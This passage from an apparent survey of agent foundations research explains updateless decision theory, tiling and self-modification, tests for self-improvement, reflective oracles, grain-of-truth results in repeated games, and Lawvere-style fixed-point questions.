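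Troll Bridge is harder because, as long as f(n) keeps growing, even the early stage will eventually include the Löbian proof that crossing is bad. Demski therefore expected the agent to stop crossing. Paul Christiano doubted this and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the money wanted to cross. In the capped market described earlier, such a trader keeps the agent crossing.

### Too early or too late

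The method requires somebody to choose f, and different choices lead to different decisions. Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the market settles the digit of pi on day 500.

| Choice of f(n) | Day on which the agent picks its policy | Price of "the digit is even" | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of n to base 2 | 20 | About 50 cents | Pay when asked |
| Square root of n | 1,000 | $1 | Refuse |

The first agent pays, but it commits after only 20 days' thought, when the inductor's prices may still be nonsense. For the logarithm to allow 1,000 days of thought, n would need 302 digits. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays even when the digit is easy to compute has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

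In one of Demski's examples, it may always be too late for an agent to fix its policy. A creator wants flowers planted and builds an agent with some arbitrary goal. The creator reads the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. It should therefore adopt a policy of planting, but only if it picks the policy before it knows that it exists. If its first axioms already describe the agent or contain its sensory data, it can infer at once that it exists, and it then has no reason to plant.

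Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like counterfactual mugging at the beginning and deciding what to do as soon as one turned up. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage, in which the inductor runs for f(f(n)) days and its beliefs at that point determine how to use the beliefs on day f(n) to pick the policy. If f is the logarithm to base 2 and n is 1,000,000, this first stage ends after about four days. Soto agreed that extra stages can help in some cases, but pointed out that they give more influence to very early and possibly silly beliefs. Even with extra stages, someone still has to decide how fast f should grow.

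Soto argues against any general rule for when to fix a policy, because "too early" just means that the agent has not learned enough, and "too late" means that it has learned too much. To avoid both, the agent would have to know in advance which information to use. It would need either lucky initial beliefs or a long time to think, and in that time it would learn the information it wanted to ignore. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto also considers the suggestion that an agent could learn everything and then decide what to ignore. He replies that the agent loses the advantage of choosing early if this decision depends on everything it has learned, and otherwise is not using the information.

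Fixing a policy early can be dangerous, as in the game of Chicken. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other has already committed to going straight. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps even before thinking about what the other is likely to do, since the driver might conclude that the other will not swerve. If both commit to going straight for this reason, they crash.

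Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent does not need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information. Agents with different initial beliefs will decide this differently, so they may fail to coordinate. Soto does not show that such failures will be common, and acknowledges that some rules of thumb about what is safe to learn may work very well.

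One commenter proposed that agents should take account of everything they compute but remain updateless about what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in the bet on the digit of pi, a loss the commenter accepted because such bets seem rare. Soto doubted that one can always separate computations from observations, and worried that other agents might exploit anyone who followed the rule. The LessWrong wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes another compromise, in which an agent allows some changes to its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

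*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example that suggests when an agent should use what it learns. In its version of counterfactual mugging, the agent pays $10 on heads and can receive $100 on tails. The coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose Omega's reward depends on what the agent would do after seeing these same practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 10/12 after nine heads in ten tosses, so the agent should pay, and 11/12 after ten heads in ten, so it should refuse.

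But suppose the reward depends on how likely the agent is to pay across *all* the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay even after ten heads. An updateless agent can therefore behave as if it had updated, unless doing so would affect its payoff in cases where it saw something else. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own computations the same way. They do not yet know how to define an "observation" for an agent whose beliefs change simply because it has thought for longer.

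### When an agent leaves its later choices alone

An early policy is of little use if the agent later abandons it. An agent that expects to make a choice it now disapproves of has a reason to rewrite its own code. For example, a causal decision theorist who learns about Newcomb's problem before the prediction would want to become a one-boxer. Researchers say a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

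Early work on tiling studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and found that Löb's theorem limits how far such agents can trust their own future conclusions. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximise expected utility. Their proofs, which they call sketches, cover two versions of UDT, one that picks a whole policy at once and one that picks the best action for each situation separately.

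The two versions can act differently in the following game. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The version that picks a whole policy chooses green twice. The other version may choose red twice, because if it expects to press red on one occasion, red is also the better choice on the other.

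Tiling is easy to prove for an agent that picks a whole policy. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself leads to the same outward behaviour as some policy in which it does not. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, rewriting cannot give the agent an advantage. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes all its choices in one calculation and never has to trust a later choice that it cannot predict.

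Their main theorem is about the version that considers one situation at a time. It assumes that the agent judges everything by a single coherent prior, and makes five further assumptions:

- Rewriting a later choice has the same expected utility as pretending to rewrite it and then making that choice anyway.
- Each rewrite changes the agent's choice in exactly one other situation, and cannot install further rewrites.
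- The agent knows that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility in each situation, although it may not know which action that is.
- The action that looks best in a later situation, taken alone, is also part of the best combination of a present and a later action. This rules out problems like the two buttons.
- If the agent assumes only that its later action will be its part of the best combination, it expects at least as much as if it knew which action that was.

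Suppose the agent is considering on Monday whether to rewrite its choice for Tuesday. The proof runs as follows:

1. By the first assumption, rewriting is worth the same as an ordinary Monday action combined with a particular Tuesday action.
2. This cannot be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary Monday action and a Tuesday action.
3. By the last assumption, the agent expects at least as much from the best Monday action if it assumes only that on Tuesday it will do its part of the best combination.
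4. By the fourth assumption, that part is the action that will look best on Tuesday. By the third, the agent already knows that it will take whichever action looks best, so step 3 assumed nothing new. Rewriting is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday.

The agent needs to know how good its choice on Tuesday will be, but not what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. The theorem relies on logical omniscience here, since an agent with limited time may badly misjudge what its later calculations will achieve.

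The first assumption is also demanding, and it can fail when the predictor is weak. Such a predictor may foresee that a rewritten agent will take one box, because the new code is simple, but be unable to follow the original agent's longer reasoning. The rewritten agent then gets the million and the original may not, even if both would take one box.

### Replacing omniscience with learning

A logical inductor seems a natural replacement for the omniscient prior, but earlier tiling results for inductors were narrow. In one, the agent learns to trust its own future actions over those of any efficient program that ignores the inductor's prices, but only for a fixed number of steps. The proof treats the payoff as a function of the agent's actions alone, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The proof also does not cover switching to a program as powerful as the agent, because the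 agent must be able to work out in advance what the alternative would do. Extending the trust to longer periods is difficult because the agent has to trust itself at every step, and a small doubt about each step may be enough to keep it from starting a long plan.

An inductor's early beliefs are also a bad prior for an updateless agent. Demski and colleagues mention that Soto and Demski had earlier tried to build UDT on an inductor, but the attempt produced neither a good version of UDT nor a tiling theorem. One obstacle is that, to plan for what it might believe tomorrow, the agent needs probabilities for complete lists of tomorrow's prices, and a sentence containing such a list is far longer than any sentence the market assigns a price to today. Sam Eisenstat found a way to assign probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update.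 However, his conditions are too weak, because a market can meet them by assigning probability one to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. Any change is then an event to which it gave probability zero.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) tries to prove the theorem of Demski and colleagues without assuming omniscience. It is an unsigned working note on a personal website, so its proofs carry less weight than theirs, which are only sketches. The note allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε, and shows that rewriting can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. It then uses the auction among hypotheses from the theory of bounded inductive rationality to argue that the average error tends to zero as the agent learns.

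This is a plausible way to weaken the assumption about later choices, but an average is a poor safeguard against permanent changes. Suppose the agent made a serious error in every round whose number was a perfect square. It would make 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million, so its error rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and continue towards zero. But the errors would never stop, and a single one could lead the agent to rewrite itself permanently.

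The note's main result also requires the agent's choices in the two situations to be independent. This excludes many of the cases UDT was designed for, since a program that reasons the same way in two situations will often make connected choices. The note proposes two alternatives to this condition. One requires the agent's present choice to be best whatever it does later. The other requires the agent to explore, which brings back the danger of trying harmful actions.

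Even an agent that trusts its own choices may want to test proposed improvements to its code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can always give an answer while accepting every improvement and rejecting every other change. The proof is another diagonal argument, in which a proposed new version of the agent runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Adding randomness to the test does not help if its probability of error must stay below a fixed bound.

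A test can succeed if it scores a limited number of proposals and can compute each score in a limited time. It can then try every proposal and accept only those that raise the score. But the score may differ from what the designer cares about, and the paper shows that a series of accepted changes can keep raising the score while the agent's true performance falls.

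## Oracles that answer self-referential questions at random

A test for self-improvements that must be nearly right every time still fails if it can use randomness. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) relaxes this requirement in one case. It describes a hypothetical oracle that answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle, and that may answer at random only when a question falls exactly on the borderline.

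A *reflective oracle* takes a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and call the oracle. Suppose that M always finishes and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle then has to answer the question "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" as follows:

| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| More than p | Always 1 (yes) |
| Less than p | Always 0 (no) |
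| Exactly p | 1 or 0, with any probabilities |

Each call is a fresh draw. Two calls with the same borderline question can get different answers, and neither answer affects the other.

### The liar program

A program can ask the oracle about itself and do the opposite:

```
def liar():
    if oracle(liar, 0.5) == 1:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, and we can check which values of q satisfy the rules.

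| q | Liar outputs 1 with probability | Required answer | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always 0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Always 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Always 1 | No |

The oracle's probability q of answering 1 must be exactly one half. If q were higher, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer 0, which would make q zero. If q were lower, the oracle should always answer 1, which would make q one.

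Calling the oracle more often doesn't help the program. Suppose it calls the oracle 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer. If each answer is a fair coin toss, the majority is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the program still outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.2, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8. This resembles the sentence about its own price, which a logical inductor comes to price at 80 cents. With a threshold of 0, the oracle must always answer 1, although the program then never outputs 1. The rules allow this because the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the threshold, but it means a borderline answer can be wrong every time.

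No oracle could always say correctly whether a probability is exactly zero. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is exactly zero, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. If the oracle ever answered yes, the program would sometimes output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle never answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the probability would be zero and the oracle's answer of no would be wrong.

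### Why such an oracle exists

The liar needs only one number, but a reflective oracle has to handle every program at once, including programs that ask about each other in long loops. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists. One gives the probability of the answer 1 for every question, and the other gives the probability of the output 1 for every program. The lists have to fit together:

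- The answers must obey the three rules, given the probabilities listed for the programs.
- A program's probability must follow from what the program does in its first step. If it tosses a fair coin, its probability is the average of the probabilities for the two ways it could continue. If it calls the oracle and gets 1 with probability q, the two continuations have weights q and 1 − q.

For any pair of lists, these conditions determine which pairs may replace it. A reflective oracle is a pair that may replace itself. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem requires the permitted replacements to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted pairs is also permitted. It also requires any limit of permitted replacements to be permitted.

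The theorem applies because the oracle can randomise. In the liar's case, the required answer drops from 1 to 0 as q passes 0.5. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at that point, no value of q would match. Because every probability is allowed there, a vertical line joins the two parts of the graph, and it includes the point where the probability is 0.5 and so equals q.

For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a construction that uses ordinary game theory. Each question gets a player, whose probability of playing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1. A program may call the oracle several times and needs independent answers, so each player has copies. Other players play a variant of matching pennies against the copies, which forces the copies to use the same probabilities as the original. With ten questions and at most three calls per program,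 the game has 10 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 70 players. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds answer probabilities for the oracle.

### Agents whose world contains their equals

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code never finish. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it lets a program predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use the same oracle. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use that same reflective oracle.

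An agent with two actions can use it as follows, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

1. Write a program E that calculates the payoff u₁ of action 1 and the payoff u₀ of action 0, then outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.
2. Ask the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half.
3. Take action 1 if the answer is 1, and action 0 if it is 0.

In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the $10 note, with a payoff of 1, and action 0 be taking the $5 note, with a payoff of 0.5. E outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes the $10. The agent makes one oracle call and stops, without running E itself, so other programs can query the oracle about the agent without starting an endless loop. An agent with more actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

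E calculates the payoffs using a model of the world in which it can replace the agent's action and leave everything else unchanged. The agent is therefore a causal decision theorist. It avoids spurious counterfactuals because the model already specifies what each action would cause, but it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against a copy of itself.

Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, where agent 1 wins if the coins match and agent 2 wins if they differ. Let s₁ and s₂ be their probabilities of showing heads, which is action 1 for both. Agent 1 wins with probability s₂ if it shows heads and 1 − s₂ if it shows tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability s₂. Agent 1 is in effect asking whether agent 2 shows heads more than half the time. By the same calculation, agent 2 is asking whether agent 1 shows *tails* more than half the time.

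If s₂ were above one half, agent 1 would always show heads, and agent 2 would then always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. If s₂ were below one half, agent 1 would always show tails, and agent 2 would then always show heads, which is also a contradiction. So s₂ is one half, and similar reasoning gives the same value for s₁. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to two borderline questions, since neither agent has an instruction to toss a coin.

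Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. An opponent here is just another program in the environment, whereas game theorists usually have to list the players separately from the rest of the game.

### A prior that contains the other player's strategy

These agents have the text of each other's programs, whereas players of a repeated game usually have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in such a game eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that it gives positive probability to what the others actually do.

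Priors for which this is true are hard to find. Each player chooses the best response to its own beliefs, so the class of strategies that the players consider possible must also contain those best responses. A small class can meet this condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose every strategy cooperates until some fixed round or until anybody defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting soon does best to start just before, which is also a strategy in this class. But the only thing such a player can learn about an opponent is when it will start defecting.

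The class of all computable strategies is large, but it may not contain a player's best response. Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can learn to predict every computable opponent. A player whose prior covers the whole class therefore needs an uncomputable method, and its best response may be uncomputable too. Opponents who consider only computable strategies give that response a probability of zero. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* points out that AIXI has this problem and so cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI.

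Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem using the class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. A 2016 version of the paper gave the first solution of this kind. According to the later version, the earlier one did not correctly state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it dealt with players who do not know the game. The solution has four parts:

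1. *List the strategies.* Some programs never finish, and in ordinary computability theory nobody can list exactly those that do. A reflective oracle can fill in the missing outputs. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. Every program on the list therefore gives a complete strategy.
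2. *Combine them.* Give each strategy a positive weight, and use the weighted mixture as a prior. A program with the oracle can compute a strategy that always assigns at least as much probability as this mixture.
3. *Choose the best response.* Given this prior, a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes. Estimates alone cannot settle an exact tie, since the program would keep calculating forever. The agent therefore asks the oracle which action is better, and the oracle may answer at random if they are equal.
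4. *Close the circle.* The best response is a strategy that a program can compute with the oracle. It was therefore on the list from the start, and every other player's prior gives it a positive probability.

The first part uses the oracle's answers to simulate a coin with the right bias. Suppose the number for some program is 0.4. A second program asks the oracle whether this number is above 0.5, gets the answer 0, and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it outputs that answer and stops. On tails, it asks whether the number is above 0.25, the midpoint of the remaining interval, and repeats the procedure. The successive answers are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, the binary digits of 0.4. The second program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 0.4. It finishes with probability 1, after an average of two questions.

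The positive weights ensure that the players learn. A predictor loses one bit when it gives the actual event a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. If a player's prior gives the opponent's true strategy a weight of one in a thousand, then over the whole game the player loses at most about 10 bits more than somebody who knew the strategy, so it cannot keep making serious errors.

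Wyeth and colleagues prove that such players come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game with known payoffs where all players see every move. In matching pennies, their play must come to look random, although a Bayesian player never needs to randomise to maximise its expected payoff.

A Bayesian player that doesn't know the game either may never learn it, because it may think that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. With this method, in any computable game with any number of players, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response to the others tends to 1.

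These strategies are also *limit-computable*. An ordinary program can print guesses for each of their probabilities that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell when the guesses are close. The halting problem is also limit-computable, because one can guess that a program never stops and change the guess if it does. The 2016 version showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable for programs that output 0 or 1, and Wyeth and colleagues extend this to programs with more possible outputs.

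### Predictors that include themselves

The players above form beliefs about their opponents but treat their own actions as free choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including the agent itself, and the agent follows evidential decision theory.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose the agent thinks its opponent will match its move with probability m, whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so the agent cooperates if m is above three quarters. A belief that m is high can come from evidence, since two agents may have the same designer or may have found similar solutions to the same problem. It can also come from the prior, which in the paper favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with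 two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

If the prior contains a grain of truth, these agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are connected with other agents' actions. The grain of truth makes an agent's predictions accurate for what happens, but it doesn't correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes. The paper also defines an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the policies are the best ones given the true connections between the agents, but its convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind.

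*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies prediction alone. Solomonoff's predictor performs nearly as well as every hypothesis in its class, but its forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses are. Adding an ordinary deterministic oracle makes both more powerful, but the predictor is still harder to compute than the hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor can belong to its own class, so other hypotheses in the class can use its forecasts.

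We can see the effect by repeating Putnam's construction. A program asks the oracle whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above one half of being a 1, then outputs the opposite. This program belongs to the predictor's class. If its weight is one in a thousand, the predictor's total expected loss is at most about 10 bits more than the program's. Whenever the forecast is above or below one half, the program's next bit is certain and the predictor incurs a loss of more than one bit. This happens fewer than ten times on average. At every other step, the forecast is exactly one half, and the oracle's random answer determines the bit.

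Kusum uses the same property to show that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The predictor can learn the rule for the even-numbered bits even if no hypothesis correctly describes the whole sequence. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this rule, but a version whose probabilities always add up to 1 does learn it.

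The proof constructs a rival predictor that follows the rule on even-numbered bits and copies the original predictor's forecasts on odd-numbered bits. The rival is in the class, so the original predictor's total loss can exceed the rival's by only a fixed number of bits. The two have the same loss on odd-numbered bits, and the rival has no loss on even-numbered bits, so the difference is the original predictor's loss on even-numbered bits. If the limit is 20 bits, the original predictor can give the correct even-numbered bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times. The argument also covers a predictor that has to label a series of examples chosen by an adversary.

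Kusum proves a similar result for rules that only limit a probability to some range, and shows that the predictor has a form of calibration on every sequence. One can also choose the predictor so that its forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class.

### Oracles for conditional questions

An ordinary reflective oracle doesn't determine what an evidential agent should expect from an action it takes with probability zero. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain to take the $5 may therefore expect $0 from taking the $10, and so never take it. This equilibrium is fragile, because if the agent took the $10 even once in a million times, its conditional estimate would be exactly $10.

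A *conditional oracle* uses this fragility to exclude the bad equilibrium. It answers questions of the form "Given that program N outputs 1, does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" To define which oracles are acceptable, we first consider a finite set of programs and every pattern of answers an oracle could give about them. A random oracle is *fully mixed* if every pattern has a positive probability. With a fully mixed oracle, the agent has some chance of taking each note, so both conditional estimates are well defined.

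The argument for the five-and-ten problem then goes as follows:

1. Take any fully mixed oracle, even one under which the agent nearly always takes the $5.
2. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent gets $10. Conditional on taking the $5, it gets $5.
3. A second oracle that correctly answers questions about the first must therefore tell the agent that the $10 is better. With the second oracle, the agent always takes the $10.
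4. An acceptable oracle has to be a limit of such first oracles and also a limit of such second oracles, or a mixture of limits of this kind. Under every second oracle the agent takes the $10 with probability 1, so it also does so in the limit.

Kakutani's theorem again guarantees that an acceptable oracle exists. The method resembles "trembling-hand" equilibrium in game theory, which requires a strategy to make sense when every player has a small chance of making a mistake. Unlike an agent that explores, this agent never has to take the $5, because the small probabilities belong only to the nearby oracles that define the acceptable one.

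The method is less reliable when an agent has more than two options. One can divide such an agent into a chain of simpler ones, each of which either takes an option or passes control to the next. This works when the options pay 5, 10 and 15. But when the first agent chooses between taking 0 and passing control, and the second chooses between ½ and 1, the method can fail because the second may always choose ½.

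Suppose that in the nearby oracles, the first agent takes the 0 in 60 per cent of the rare cases where the second would choose 1, but almost never does so otherwise. Conditional on choosing 1, the second agent then expects only 0.4, so ½ looks better. This "threat" has probability zero in the limit, but it still determines what the second agent does. *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1* describes the general problem. Conditional oracles ensure that every action has an expectation, but they allow agents to behave irrationally in the very rare cases on which those expectations depend.

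### Can agents respond to agents in every possible way?

The liar program leads to a more abstract question. Suppose each agent in a collection observes one other agent and then takes action A with some probability. If the collection includes an agent for every possible way of responding to its members, how rich can it be?

If the agents had to respond with a definite "left" or "right", the diagonal argument would make this impossible. F. William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem of 1969 gives the general form of the argument:

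1. Let f(a, b) be what agent a does when it observes agent b, and suppose the collection contains an agent for every response.
2. Take any rule g for changing one action into another, and consider the response "do g of whatever the observed agent does when it observes itself".
3. Some agent c responds in this way, so f(c, b) = g(f(b, b)) for every agent b.
4. Let c observe itself. Then f(c, c) = g(f(c, c)), so g leaves at least one action unchanged.

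Swapping left and right changes both actions, so no collection of this kind exists. But if the responses are probabilities and g is continuous, there is no contradiction, because every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself leaves some point unchanged.

*Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2018) asks whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X *onto* the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. A topological space is a set with a notion of closeness. Here X is the collection of agents, and the map takes each agent to the function that describes its behaviour. Continuity means that a small change to an agent makes only a small change to its behaviour. The question is a converse of Lawvere's theorem, which derives fixed points from such a map, because here the fixed points are already known to exist and the map is not.

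A positive answer would connect two families of results. Lawvere's theorem underlies quines, Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem, while Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and its relatives underlie Nash equilibria, logical inductors and reflective oracles. With such a space, one could derive Brouwer's theorem for the interval from Lawvere's.

Garrabrant reports a partial negative result by Sam Eisenstat, that the map cannot be a homeomorphism, which would match agents with responses one to one and be continuous in both directions. If it were, Lawvere's argument would give a way to choose a fixed point for every continuous function so that the fixed point varied continuously with the function, and no such method exists. In the comments, David Simmons also ruled out every locally compact Polish space, a class that includes the line, the plane and most other familiar spaces.

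McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gives a general negative answer. The theorem states that no topological space A has both of these properties:

- The *exponential topology* exists on the set of continuous functions from A to [0, 1]. This is a notion of closeness between responses under which a family of responses varies continuously exactly when the resulting probability varies continuously with the responding agent and the observed agent together.
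- There is a continuous map from A onto that set of functions.

The first condition matters because some spaces have no exponential topology. Another version of Garrabrant's question drops this condition and asks only for a continuous function of two agents that includes every continuous response. The theorem does not cover that version for spaces without the exponential topology.

One step of McCallum's proof looks wrong. It requires a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself and a collection of numbers, closed under computation, that contains a full description of the function but none of its fixed points. Such functions exist for a square, but every computable continuous function from the interval to itself has a computable fixed point. The theorem may still be true, but the proof does not seem to establish it.

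McCallum also describes a positive answer that uses two notions of closeness for the same set of agents. Each agent is a string of 0s and 1s of uncountable length. When we ask how an agent's response depends on the agent itself, a neighbourhood may fix countably many bits of the string. When we ask how the response depends on the agent it observes, a neighbourhood may fix only finitely many. An agent's behaviour can therefore change abruptly between strings that an observer has to treat as close. McCallum admits that this set of agents is perhaps too large for practical use.

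Programs with a reflective oracle give a simpler positive answer if we replace continuity with computability. Each program reads the text of another program, and the oracle supplies the output if a program never finishes. A list of all these programs then includes one for every response that a program can compute with the oracle. The diagonal argument rules out such a list for ordinary programs that always finish. With the oracle, the argument only produces another liar, which outputs 1 half the time when it reads its own text.

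This collection contains a "FairBot" for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, and an "UnfairBot", which cooperates with 1 minus its opponent's probability. If the two played each other with definite answers, they would contradict each other, but with probabilities each cooperates half the time.

### What a reflective oracle cannot do

No program that always finishes can serve as a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. If one could, a contrary program could examine the oracle's code and calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question "Does the contrary program output 1 with probability greater than one half?" The contrary program would then output 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise.

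If the program outputs 0, the supposed oracle should never answer 1, but it does so at least 40 per cent of the time. If the program outputs 1, the oracle should always answer 1, but it does so at most 60 per cent of the time. The liar that makes 1,001 calls cannot produce this contradiction because it only samples the answers. When the true probability is exactly one half, the majority of its samples is still random, whereas a program that can calculate the probability always gives the same output.

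*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that only answers questions about programs with a short enough running time. By the argument above, that running time must be too short for the programs to calculate the oracle's probabilities. Like a logical inductor, the oracle therefore needs more computing power than the programs it can predict, so the oracle and the programs are no longer complete equals.

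There are also many reflective oracles. If a program asks the oracle whether it is likely to output 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, its probability of outputting 1 can consistently be 0, one half or 1. The same thing happens when two agents want to meet at a station and each must choose to wait on the north or south side. Both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't.

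| Oracle | Agent 1 chooses the north side | Agent 2 chooses the north side | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always | Always | 1 |
| Second | Never | Never | 1 |
| Third | Half the time | Half the time | 0.5 |

All three oracles satisfy the rules, and both agents choose a best response under each. The agents cannot escape the third equilibrium by reasoning, because the oracle fixes what each expects of the other. The theory doesn't explain why they would have one oracle rather than another, or why they would share the same one. Wyeth and colleagues therefore say that their result makes Nash equilibria natural only to the extent that it is natural to give the players a common oracle.

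Finally, the random answers have to stay private. If agent 2 in matching pennies could see the oracle's answer to agent 1 before moving, it would know which side agent 1 was about to show and win every round. The oracle cannot prevent this, because it answers questions about probabilities, not the outcomes of particular draws. If a program could query the oracle about its own output on *this* run, it could output the opposite, and neither answer would be right.

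Suppose researchers ask a reflective oracle whether Bob, the rebel in Askell's example, will act with probability greater than one half, and show him a printout of the answer. Bob always does the opposite of what the printout suggests. The oracle therefore has to answer yes half the time and no half the time, so Bob acts with probability one half.
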